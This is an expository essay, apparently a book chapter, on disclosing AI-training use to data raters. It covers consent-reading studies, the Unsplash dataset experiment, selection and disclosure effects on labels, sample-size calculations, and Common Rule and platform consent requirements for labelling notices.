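For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 74% used a "quick join" button that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, and 98% missed clauses that let the company share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment.

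A research notice is much shorter than those terms, so more people may read it, but raters who are paid per task lose earnings while they read. Students who refused the terms had spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading may have put them off, or people who were already wary may have read more carefully. In either case, a high rate of agreement may be partly due to people not reading the terms.

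Getting people to read a consent form is a separate problem from helping them understand it. In *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (2004), James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials. Rewritten or redesigned forms significantly improved understanding in 6 of 15 trials, video or other multimedia in 3 of 12, and longer conversations with a member of staff in 3 of 5. Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes worked in all 5 trials that tried it, although people may have memorised the answers without understanding them better.

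The hypothetical laboratory could talk to its 20 students and 10 staff members, but not easily to 200 strangers on a platform. Asking the platform raters a couple of questions about the notice would be more realistic. The questions should cover facts that could change someone's mind, such as whether the labels will train a chatbot, rather than minor details that only show the rater scrolled to the end.

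Dividing consent into smaller decisions may not help much. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) compared a single consent screen with a sequence of steps. It found no significant difference in effort or ease of use, and average willingness to share health data was the same in both versions. Several participants asked for clearer disclosure of AI use at the start. One assumed that AI was involved as soon as people shared data with researchers, and another felt "powerless" in the face of AI.

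If Treiman and colleagues are right, a notice may shift the labels when people understand it, but leaves them almost unchanged when nobody reads it. A team that wants stable data could therefore be tempted to write a dull notice that everyone will click past. It would then have recorded consent from 230 people, most of whom did not know what they had agreed to.

### Photographers who found their work in an AI dataset

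Knowing about AI training can also change whether people contribute. The best evidence from real behaviour comes from Unsplash, where photographers let others use their pictures for free. In August 2020 the company released 25,000 nature photographs for commercial and non-commercial use, including AI training. It paid the photographers nothing and gave them no way to opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

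Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one photograph in the release with 3,754 whose photographs met the same criteria but didn't get in. Unsplash had asked its database for eligible photographs, stopped at 25,000 and specified no order, so it was largely a matter of chance which ones it picked. The researchers then used a *difference-in-differences* method, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

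$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{in the release}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{left out}}.$$

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a pandemic or a website redesign. It works only if the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did in the 18 months before the release.

The photographers whose pictures were in the dataset had been uploading an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Its release reduced this by about 1.1 pictures, or 37%. Photographers with one picture in the dataset cut their uploads by 22%, and those with several by 45%. The drop was larger among photographers who advertised themselves as available for hire and those with professional equipment. The drop grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when image generators that anyone could run at home became available.

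Few photographers left Unsplash altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the accounts with pictures in the release had disappeared, compared with 3.8% of the others. Photographs in the release were slightly more likely to still be online. A smaller group of photographers who also used Instagram slowed their uploads to Unsplash but not to Instagram, so they hadn't simply lost interest in sharing pictures.

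The release also changed which pictures Unsplash received. Judging by descriptions of their content, new uploads from affected contributors were about 30% less novel than expected from the existing collection. Peukert and colleagues attribute this mainly to who was still uploading, and only partly to individuals changing their style. A difference in a dataset caused by who takes part is called a *selection effect*.

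They also estimate that releasing the entire catalogue for commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39% over three years. This figure is speculative because they assume that all contributors would react like those whose pictures were in the first release. Those contributors were unusually active, and their pictures had already impressed Unsplash's editors.

These reactions may not fully carry over to raters. A photographer's pictures already exist, may have taken years of practice to make, and can compete with the output of the AI trained on them. Unsplash also told its contributors only after they had uploaded their pictures. A rater normally hears about the use before starting, is paid for each task, and has no other use for a judgement about two chatbot answers. Raters therefore have less reason to feel robbed, and because they need the money, they have more reason to continue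 despite misgivings.

Peukert and colleagues' natural experiment measured the effect of having your own photographs in Unsplash's dataset. It didn't measure the effect of telling people, because Unsplash announced the release on its blog and sent blog summaries to newsletter subscribers whether or not it had picked their photographs. The experiment does show how people react to a use of their work that they didn't choose, which is a good reason to ask them first.

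Contributors whose pictures were in the release were three times as likely as the comparison group to join Unsplash+, a paid programme that doesn't allow AI training. This suggests that they cared about the terms on offer as well as the principle. A rater who dislikes one use of their data might accept a different project, or the same project for more pay.

### How many people agree when someone asks?

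In studies that ask permission, most people say yes. Wildemann and Ambach built a chatbot that answered questions about Swiss ballot initiatives and asked 205 users whether they would donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. About 92% agreed, even though questions about a ballot can reveal a person's politics.

The researchers had expected two additions to raise the donation rate. Some participants saw a label describing the data and its safeguards, modelled on food nutrition labels. Some got a dashboard to limit how researchers used their conversations and for how long. Neither detectably changed the donation rate, which was already so high that there was little room for an increase. But people with the dashboard used it to restrict their data. Without it, they would have had to choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and most would apparently have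 given more than they wanted to.

People may even be more willing to take part when a study mentions model training. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, showed each of 157 people 12 descriptions of hypothetical studies involving conversations with a chatbot. People were more willing to join if the researchers would use the data for model training or personalisation, and less willing if the researchers would keep it longer or give more people access to it. They were no less willing if a company ran the chatbot instead of a federal body.

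*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) similarly found that consent and anonymisation affected how appropriate people considered hypothetical data sharing. The recipient and purpose made no difference, even between a hospital and a technology company, or between research and advertising.

This is hard to reconcile with the responses of the photographers, or of the data workers who worried about surveillance and war. The simplest explanation is that the studies asked about different things. Someone imagining a chat about a harmless topic has little to lose, whereas a photographer may lose customers. The hypothetical choices also had no real consequences, and none involved giving data to a military. The Swiss users did make a real choice, but it was about a non-commercial project in a country where people tend to trust institutions. They had also already agreed to join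 a study about AI, so the results probably leave out people who wanted nothing to do with it.

People may react badly to vagueness as well as to bad news. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei and Bizer, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people were offered AI-personalised product choices in return for data that might leak to price-setting algorithms. A stated 30% risk of a leak didn't put people off, but an unclear risk did. The experiment involved shopping rather than labelling, but it gives some reason to think that "we may share your data with partners" could lose more raters than a plain account of who the partners are.

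*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in how willing 240 people were to share data with a transparent AI system and with an opaque one. General trust in AI mattered more. Teams should disclose because raters are entitled to know, but they shouldn't count on disclosure to help with recruitment.

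Rates of agreement can also reflect the design of a consent form more than people's choices. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined the machine-readable signals that websites use to opt out of AI training. On its lists of Czech and Slovak sites, about three quarters of the opt-outs came from a dominant platform's default setting rather than from the site owners. A pre-ticked consent box could similarly make it appear that a large majority of raters had chosen to agree.

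Raters have a real choice only if they can afford to refuse. Falen, an interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, labels material about severe mental health problems. If a session is too hard, she can turn it down and her company gives her a less distressing one. A laboratory could likewise offer a different task to raters who object to how their data will be used, so that they don't lose the day's income.

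### What refusals do to the data

The size of the selection effect depends on how many people refuse and on how differently they would have answered. Let $p$ be the share who agree, $a$ the average answer among them, and $d$ the average answer that the others would have given. The dataset's average is $a$, whereas everyone's would have been $pa + (1-p)d$. The difference is

$$a - [pa + (1-p)d] = (1-p)(a-d).$$

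Suppose 60% of the people who agree prefer the laboratory's new chatbot, but only 40% of those who refuse would have preferred it. If 92% agree, selection raises the measured preference by 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 percentage points. If only 60% agree, selection raises it by 0.40 × 20, or 8 points.

Refusals can't shift a percentage like this one by more than the share of people who refuse. When 92% agree, the result can be off by at most 8 points for this reason, whatever the refusers think. An error of that size couldn't erase a 20-point lead for the new chatbot, but it could erase a 3-point lead.

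The calculation covers only people who saw the notice and decided whether to take part. It leaves out everyone who skipped the task after seeing "AI" in its title, and a platform may not tell the team how many did. A low overall refusal rate can also hide a serious loss. For example, if only 5% of raters refuse, they might still include most of the professional translators, who don't want to train a translation system. The team would have plenty of labels, but would have lost many of the people who could spot subtle translation errors. The stronger reaction of professional photographers suggests this could happen in practice.

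### Does knowing the purpose change the work?

Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner (2013) ran the experiment closest to ordinary labelling in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. They hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that they were labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers. They gave the other two groups no purpose, but told one of them that the researchers would discard their work. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

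Workers who knew the task had a medical purpose were more likely to take the job and labelled more images than workers who were told no purpose, but the quality of their labels did not differ significantly. Workers who expected the researchers to discard their labels did about as much work as those told no purpose, but the quality of their labels was lower.

The experiment tests the effect of disclosure itself, because everyone did the same task and only the explanation differed. However, helping cancer research is about the most attractive purpose a labelling task could have. Telling people that their labels will help a company sell a chatbot might motivate nobody, and telling them that their labels will help to automate customer service might drive some of them away. The experiment supports McKee's view that people can find work more meaningful when they know its purpose, provided that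 they like that purpose.

Raters may also respond to information about how a system learns. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed data from 657, after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no such information. The songs came at random from the same pool for everyone, so only the participants' beliefs about the algorithm differed.

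People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 rated by people who thought that listening time mattered most (the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9). Compared with people who received no information, the first group gave about three more ratings and the second about three fewer.

Cen and colleagues also varied what participants expected to gain. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped more songs within five seconds and clicked more on the other controls.

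Participants seem to have been steering the algorithm, although a wish to please the researchers may explain part of the difference. Telling people that an algorithm tracks likes sounds rather like a request for likes, but people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes even though their message didn't mention them. Those expecting recommendations also made more use of controls that the researchers never mentioned. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they steered the algorithms on the services they normally use, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones.

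The study compared different descriptions of what the algorithm used and who would benefit. It didn't compare disclosure with silence, because all the participants knew that someone was learning from their behaviour. The results are still relevant to what a notice says. If the invented laboratory tells raters that it will train on their choices but not on their spoken explanations, some will probably put less care into the explanations. Chatbot raters have a weaker incentive to adjust their behaviour than the listeners did, because the next version of the chatbot won't learn their personal tastes.

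Changing the question can change the labels even when the purpose stays hidden or stays the same. For *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge material such as photographs of dogs, outfits and meals. Some raters answered factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing that a housing policy banned aggressive dogs. Others read the policy and decided whether each dog broke it. The researchers then counted a factual "yes" as a violation and compared the two sets of labels.

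The factual raters' labels led to more findings of a violation. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for outfits judged against a dress code to about 20 for dogs. People who know the rule apparently make allowances, for example for a dog that is baring its teeth but is obviously playing. A model trained on the factual labels would enforce the rule more harshly than people would.

This experiment changed the task and not the disclosure, since both groups could have received the same notice about AI training. But a disclosure can also change how raters understand the task. Suppose a team asks raters whether comments are "hostile", and half the raters learn from the notice that a company will use the labels to remove comments and suspend the people who wrote them. Those raters may judge who deserves a suspension instead of judging tone. Their labels would differ because the notice had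 supplied a rule that the instructions left out. If the team wants raters to apply that rule, it should put it in the instructions, where every rater will see it, because only a few will read the notice.

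## Designing a collection that allows for the effect of disclosure

To decide whether a disclosure effect is a problem, a team first has to decide what its labels should represent. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make this explicit, and distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

### What the labels are for

In the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them.

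In the *evidence* model, raters help the designers find out a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people find a word offensive.

In the *authority* model, a representative group of raters decides how the system should behave, like a small legislature, and the designers have reason to comply even when they disagree. Coyne recommends this model for questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy.

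Coyne doesn't discuss disclosure effects, but the three roles help to show when such an effect is an error. It is an error if raters are supplying evidence about ordinary behaviour, such as which offers people accept in everyday bargaining. If raters instead have authority over what offers an AI *should* make, the extra rejections from people who know about the training may be the answer the team wanted. Labels from people who didn't know about it would then be worse, because people can't sensibly exercise authority they don't know they have.

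This defence has limits. On Coyne's account, raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers have agreed to give it to them. Two hundred workers from a platform don't meet the first condition. Raters can also exaggerate. Someone who wants chatbots to be slightly more cautious might pick the most cautious answer every time, and a team that took her labels literally would build a chatbot that is more cautious than she wants.

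The effects of disclosure are easier to check when raters are applying the designers' judgement to more items or reporting facts. In the first case, the designers can label a sample themselves and see whether raters who were told about the AI training agree with them more or less than raters who weren't. For factual labels, the team can include questions with known answers, such as the correct dose of a drug, since disclosure doesn't change those answers.

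The wording of a task can also push raters towards a particular role. In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" prompts raters to think like the designers. Asking what the system should be able to produce prompts them to exercise authority, because the question refers to how the designers will use the answer. A notice about AI training also refers to that use, so if only some raters read it, the dataset may mix personal judgements with votes on how the chatbot should behave.

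Routine quality checks can make this worse by removing the raters who best understood what they were doing. If a quarter of the raters read the notice and change their answers, they will be in the minority, and a team that drops raters who often disagree with the majority will tend to drop them. Coyne advises against using agreement between raters as a test of quality when the raters represent a population's preferences or exercise authority.

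The invented laboratory wants evidence about which explanations people find clear, so raters who use the clarity question to steer the chatbot introduce an error. It could ask raters which answer in each pair was easier to follow and, separately, which answer the chatbot should give. This fits Coyne's advice to split annotation into separate dimensions and design each one for its purpose. The second question might also keep raters' wishes for the chatbot from affecting their answers to the first, but that is a guess. Coyne calls for more experiments on how instructions affect raters' judgements.

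### How many raters it takes to detect the effect

Suppose people who know nothing about AI training reject 40% of unfair offers, while people who read about it reject 55%. If only a quarter of the informed group reads the explanation, and the rest behave as if nobody had told them, the informed group's average is

$$0.25 \times 55\% + 0.75 \times 40\% = 43.75\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how a 15-point effect on readers can become a 3.75-point difference between groups. A shift that small may not matter much in a dataset's average, and it is very hard to detect.

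Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

$$n = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions the team expects in the two groups, and $\alpha$ is the chance of detecting a difference when there is none, usually set at 5%. The *power*, $1-\beta$, is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, usually set at 80%. For a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, these choices give *z* values of 1.96 and 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.84.

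If everyone in the informed group reads the explanation, the team is comparing 40% with 55%:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.24 + 0.2475}{0.15^2} \approx 170 \text{ per group}.$$

If only a quarter read it, the team is comparing 40% with 43.75%:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.24 + 0.2461}{0.0375^2} \approx 2{,}710 \text{ per group}.$$

The second sample is 16 times as large because the effect has halved twice, and each halving quadruples the sample needed (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Statistical primer*).

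The team can't return to the smaller figure of 170 by comparing only the raters who read the notice with the uninformed group, because raters chose for themselves whether to read it. That figure applies only if nearly everyone in the informed group takes in the information. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients don't get the treatment assigned to them. In one heart surgery trial that Hickey and colleagues describe, 16.4% of the patients assigned to one of the two operations didn't receive it, compared with the 75% of raters in the example above who don't read the notice.

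The required sample size also depends heavily on the expected effect. If readers reject 50% of unfair offers rather than the assumed 55%, the team needs about 384 raters per group, even if everyone reads the notice. The team should also recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. If 10% leave, a group that needs 170 raters should start with 170 ÷ 0.9, or 189. This adjustment is enough only if people leave at random, which isn't the case when raters quit because of what the notice told them.

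### Correcting for many labels per rater

The figures so far are for raters who make one choice each. Most raters make many, and someone who is strict about one offer is likely to be strict about the next, so 30 choices by one person give less information than one choice by each of 30 people.

The *intracluster correlation*, $\rho$, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in labels that comes from differences between raters. If $\rho$ is 0, a rater's labels are no more alike than labels from different people, and if it is 1, each rater gives the same answer every time. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, describe the usual correction, for studies in which students in the same seminar get similar marks. Researchers multiply the ordinary sample size by the *design effect*,

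$$1 + \rho(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of students in a seminar or, here, labels per rater. With 30 labels per rater and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The team then needs 170 × 3.9, or 663 labels per group, which about 22 raters can supply.

| Share of the informed group that reads | Its average rejection rate | Raters per group, one choice each | Raters per group, 30 choices each, ρ = 0.1 | Raters per group, 30 choices each, ρ = 0.3 |
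|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 170 | 22 | 55 |
| 75% | 51.25% | 303 | 39 | 98 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 682 | 89 | 221 |
| 25% | 43.75% | 2,710 | 352 | 876 |

Extra labels from the same person soon stop helping. However many labels a rater supplies, they can't be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, which is 10 when $\rho$ is 0.1 and about 3 when it is 0.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case with language models as raters. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

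Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models using real human labels. One model copied the pattern of human answers, while the other had 30% of its answers randomly changed. On a collection of social media comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy when the simulation didn't track raters across comments. It took 2,500 ratings when the simulation kept together the batches of 20 comments that the same people had labelled. To correct for this, a team needs a code that stays with each rater across tasks, though it doesn't have to be the platform ID.

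Teams can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot, but the estimate is very uncertain if the pilot has few raters, so planning for a higher value is safer. For complicated designs, Gan recommends simulation. The team creates artificial data containing the effect it expects and runs its planned analysis, then repeats both steps more than 1,000 times and counts how often the analysis detects the effect.

Labels can also resemble each other because they concern the same question. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that this made almost no difference to Arena's votes, where the main obstacle was the small margins between chatbots. But Arena's visitors rarely enter the same question twice, whereas the invented laboratory shows everyone the same questions, so a few odd ones could affect its conclusions about the chatbots. Odd questions matter less when comparing two notices, provided that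 both groups see the same questions.

### Comparing the designs

A team can measure a disclosure effect in several ways, most of which don't require keeping anyone uninformed.

| Design | What it can measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same notice | Nothing about disclosure, because there is no comparison | The team has to guess the size of the effect |
| A random half gets a more detailed notice | The effect of detail on people who all know the essentials | The difference may be too small to detect |
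| A random half sees a reminder beside each choice | The effect of having the training in mind | Raters may take the reminder as a hint |
| A random half answers a comprehension question | The effect of making sure people understand | Some people may leave or fail |
| The same raters work before and after a fuller notice | Changes within each person | Practice and tiredness also change the labels |
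| A random half knows nothing about AI training | The effect of disclosure as a whole | The team must justify the silence and can't train on those labels without permission |

Giving every rater the same notice is fair, takes little effort, and rules out differences caused by wording. It doesn't make raters equally informed, so they must also answer a comprehension question.

Requiring people to pass a comprehension test before they consent can exclude many of them. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to review the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six formats and then answer six questions. In three of the formats, parents with fewer than five correct answers had to review the material and try again, and couldn't consent if they failed twice. About two thirds of those who tried again improved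 their scores, but 84 of the 151 parents in these groups (56%) never got at least five answers right.

A laboratory that copied this procedure could lose half its raters, disproportionately those with less education. On the first attempt, 32.1% of parents with graduate degrees passed, compared with 11.8% of those whose education ended with high school, although the study was too small for firm conclusions about such groups. But without the test, misunderstanding would go unnoticed. In the formats that let everyone consent, 97.3% of the parents who failed the test still consented.

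A labelling team can ask fewer and easier questions, put the relevant sentence beside each one and allow several attempts. If this works, the labels will be more consistent, but the total disclosure effect will also increase. In the invented example, the informed group's average would rise from 43.75% to 55% because everyone would read the disclosure. A larger effect is good if raters are deciding how an AI should act, but unwelcome if the team wants ordinary behaviour.

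Recording who opened the details takes little effort and doesn't affect the labels. It also fits Treiman and colleagues' advice in *Opting In?* that developers document these shifts in behaviour. But raters may open the details without reading them. Parents who saw Ma and colleagues' plain-text policy had to scroll to the end, yet they typically spent about 10 seconds on it and only 17.4% passed the quiz. The notice also has to mention the record, because it is information about the raters.

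A pilot can compare truthful notices without hiding any use of the data. Brief and detailed texts had similar effects in *Opting In?*, so varying the timing looks more promising than varying the length. Everyone would learn the essential facts before starting, and a random half would also see a reminder beside each choice. The team would withhold only the fact that it was comparing notices. With their ethics board's approval, Ma and colleagues similarly gave all the parents the full policy but told them only afterwards that the study was about the consent process. Each rater should see only one version, because the changes in behaviour that WashU described persisted after the training had stopped.

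Every version benefits from neutral wording. Raters can infer from "Help us build a kinder chatbot" which answers to prefer. The consent screen in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) avoids this by describing a study of "preferences regarding AI system behavior", without hinting which behaviour is better. But participants couldn't tell from it whether anyone would train a system on their answers, which a team can state just as neutrally.

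The danger of hinting may be modest online. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence that experienced Prolific participants behaved differently when they knew the researchers' hypothesis. Earlier studies had found such effects consistently only in small groups of students tested in person and when the hints were especially strong. The laboratory should therefore worry more about hinting to its 20 students than to its 200 online workers.

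Debriefing lets a team explain what it withheld, but raters who then withdraw can unbalance the experiment. If the raters who object most strongly remove their labels from one group, the two groups are no longer comparable. The team should report how many people withdrew from each group. It can also ask separately for permission to analyse the labels and to train on them, because a rater who doesn't want their labels used to train a chatbot may be happy to keep them in the comparison.

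### Justifying an uninformed control group

Leaving some raters uninformed is easiest to justify when no AI is trained on their choices, as in the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues. A laboratory that kept half its raters uninformed and then trained on their labels would benefit from work that some of them might have refused if told.

The laboratory also could not treat the uninformed group's participation as agreement. Sabrina, an interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, said that her continued data work should not be seen as consent. The laboratory would have to keep the group's labels out of any public dataset, since others could train on them.

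Researchers can sometimes justify misleading participants about AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) used AI labels although no artificial agent took part. University College Dublin's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers explained the labels afterwards. But they didn't deceive anyone about the payment rule or the consequences of their own choices. Training a chatbot is a consequence of a rater's choices, so secretly training one on their ratings would fail that standard.

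To justify leaving a group of raters uninformed, the team must also need to know the whole effect of disclosure. An uninformed group is the only direct way to measure that effect, which matters if the system has to predict ordinary behaviour. Such a group is much less useful to a team that will always inform its raters and only wants to know how to inform them.

Whether withholding disclosure is justified also depends on sample size. Hickey and colleagues note that testing too few people can be unethical because the study may contribute nothing. The calculation calls for thousands of raters to detect a 3.75-point difference, or hundreds if each makes many choices, so keeping 100 people uninformed to look for it would be hard to defend.

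### A design for the invented laboratory

The laboratory should give all 230 raters the same full notice before they start, then ask them two easy questions: whether it will train a chatbot on their choices, and whether it will publish them. Raters who answer wrongly see the relevant sentence of the notice and try again. If someone still can't answer correctly after several attempts, the laboratory should pay them for their time and not collect their labels.

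The laboratory should then randomly divide the 200 online workers into two groups of 100. One group sees the reminder "We will use your choices to train a chatbot" beside every pair of answers, and the other does not. The students and staff are too few for a useful comparison, so they all work without the reminder and the laboratory analyses their labels separately.

Each worker judges 30 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair expresses more uncertainty than the other, and the worker says which is easier to follow and which the chatbot should give. The main result, fixed in advance, is how often each group finds the more uncertain answer easier to follow. With 100 workers per group, the laboratory has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points if $\rho$ is 0.1, or about 11 points if it is 0.3. The laboratory could easily miss a smaller difference, so it should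 report the range of differences compatible with its data as well as whether the result was significant.

If that range contains only differences too small to matter, the laboratory can combine the groups. If the reminder clearly changes the clarity labels, the laboratory should judge clarity from the group without reminders and use the other group to study how raters steer the chatbot.

It doesn't need an uninformed group, because it intends to inform everyone in future collections too. But it then won't know how much even the group without reminders differs from people who have never heard of the training. For a check that raters can't influence as easily, it could show some of them a single explanation of photosynthesis and then ask them a question about photosynthesis. A rater can call an unclear explanation clear because she likes its tone, but she can't so easily use it to get the question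 right.

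## Writing the notice and reporting what raters were told

Once a team has decided what to disclose, it has to write a notice that raters unfamiliar with the project can understand in a minute or two. Most consent form templates come from medicine and psychology, where researchers study the people who sign the form. These templates cover risks and confidentiality well, but a team can complete one without mentioning that it will train a chatbot on the raters' answers.

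### What the Common Rule requires

Section 46.116 of the Common Rule lists in detail what a consent notice should contain, and a company that the rule doesn't bind can still use it as a checklist.

Some requirements in the eCFR version apply to the text as a whole. Investigators must begin with a short presentation of the key information most likely to help people see why they might or might not want to take part. They must use language people can understand and do more than list isolated facts. They may not ask anyone to give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

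The key information in a notice for a labelling task is usually what the team will do with the labels. Hardly anyone objects to a task such as comparing two explanations of photosynthesis, but some raters may object to how the labels will be used. The notice should therefore state the use in its first sentence, where a rater who reads nothing else will still see it.

Investigators must then state:

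- that the study involves research, what its purposes are, how long it takes and what people will do;
- any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts;
- any benefits that the participants or others can reasonably expect;
- any alternative treatments or procedures that might be better for the person;
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential;
- what compensation and treatment are available for injuries, if the risk is more than minimal;
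- whom to contact about the research, about participants' rights and about injuries;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that people can refuse or stop without penalty; and
- if the researchers collect identifiable private information, either that they might remove the identifiers and reuse or share the rest for future research without asking again, or that they won't.

The items on treatments and injuries rarely matter for labelling, but the one on risks does, though it is easy to skip because most labelling is just dull. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring complex ethical challenges data annotation*, a researcher describes companies that have workers evaluate very disturbing content without being open about what the data might contain. Some of those workers were traumatised. A team that asks people to read abuse should name the kind of abuse in the notice, so that anyone who has suffered it can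 choose another task.

The rule also lists facts to include when relevant, such as how many people will take part and what happens if someone withdraws. This list is old-fashioned. Researchers who collect blood or tissue must tell people whether anyone may use it for commercial profit and whether the donors will get a share, but the list has no matching item for labels or speech, even though a company may build a product on them. The item on future use doesn't fill the gap because it covers only future research.

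Researchers normally have to get a signature, which can be electronic, and give the person a copy of the form. An ethics board can waive the signature when a study has minimal risk and involves nothing that people would normally sign for outside research. Many online labelling tasks would qualify, so clicking to agree may be enough. Raters should still be able to save the consent text, because otherwise they have no record of the deadline for removing their labels.

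### What to add for AI data

A standard research form needs five more facts to be a useful notice for raters. Each resembles an item in the Common Rule, which is probably why teams think they have already covered it.

| Fact to add | Nearest item in the Common Rule | Why that item isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the labels will train a system, test one or both | Purposes of the research | "To study chatbot answers" fits all three |
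| Whether a company will use the labels in a product | Future research | Building a product may not be research |
| Whether the team will publish the dataset, and what each row will contain | Future research | Anyone who downloads the data may use it for something else |
| Who can connect the labels to a person | Confidentiality | The platform, a supplier and the laboratory may each hold part of the link |
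| The date after which the team can't remove someone's labels | The right to stop | Stopping halfway doesn't remove the labels already given |

Universities have also written rules for studies on recruitment platforms. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Web-based studies*, researchers should give people the same information online as in person, and should avoid jargon. In a notice, "train a chatbot" would be much more informative to most people than "reinforcement learning from human feedback", although the second phrase is the exact name of what many teams do.

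Ohio University's *Using Third Party/Crowdsourcing Platforms for Participant Recruitment and Study Distribution* tells researchers that a platform's own consent form can't replace the one their board approved. They must explain which identifiers the platform and the study each collect, and they must avoid calling the research "work" or a "job". Avoiding those words makes sense for a psychology experiment, where a participant should feel free to leave, but it suits the invented laboratory less well. Raters whose choices train a commercial chatbot are doing something close to a job, and a notice that mentions only "research" would hide that from them.

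Raters on a platform can also lose money or reputation if a researcher rejects their work. The University of Pittsburgh asks its researchers to explain in the consent form or introduction how they will handle rejections, and to describe the platform's privacy risks. A team collecting preferences could add that it won't reject work because the rater preferred an unpopular answer, since a cautious rater may otherwise try to guess what most people would choose.

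The advice on worker IDs is harder to follow because institutions differ. York University (2023) advises researchers to avoid collecting IDs if they can, to keep any they do collect separate from the answers, and to de-identify the data after paying everyone. University of Florida's *Use of Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) for Social/Behavioral Research Projects* suggests telling workers, if it is true, that the researchers collect IDs only for payment and don't connect them with survey responses. But Prolific's *Getting consent* says researchers should store a timestamped record of each person's consent alongside their Prolific ID.

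A laboratory that offers to remove people's labels can't use Florida's sentence, since it has to know whose labels are whose until the deadline. It can instead give each rater a random code, keep the list that matches codes to IDs in a separate file, and explain this in the notice. This addresses the concern behind York's advice, though it doesn't follow the advice exactly.

Prolific also requires a consent form to cover what data the researchers will collect, how they will use and store it, how long they will keep it, whether they will share anonymised data, how to withdraw, and the legal framework. Researchers must ask people whether they have understood. Prolific's *Participants' personal data* adds a privacy notice that identifies the researcher and explains who else will receive the data. Training a model is a use of data, so a researcher who omits it breaks these rules. But the lists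 don't mention training, so someone who writes "we will use your data for research" could easily believe that they have complied. Participants also can't tell from the dashboard label for AI studies whether their data will be used for training, because the label covers both testing and training.

Researchers need Prolific's written approval to collect names, email addresses and other direct identifiers. According to Prolific's *Personal information in studies*, only selected researchers can get this approval, and the study's details page must show people, before they consent, exactly what they will have to provide. The invented laboratory should ask Prolific in advance whether its voice recordings need this approval.

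### What raters could learn from real forms

Researchers seldom publish their consent forms, but Google did for DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of ratings, the smaller from 123 people in the United States who each judged the same 350 conversations, many written to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

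*LOKI* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the terms its annotators accepted. LOKI tests whether AI models can recognise AI-generated video, images, 3D objects, sound and text. The annotators marked what looked wrong in the generated material, such as a basketball passing through the side of a hoop.

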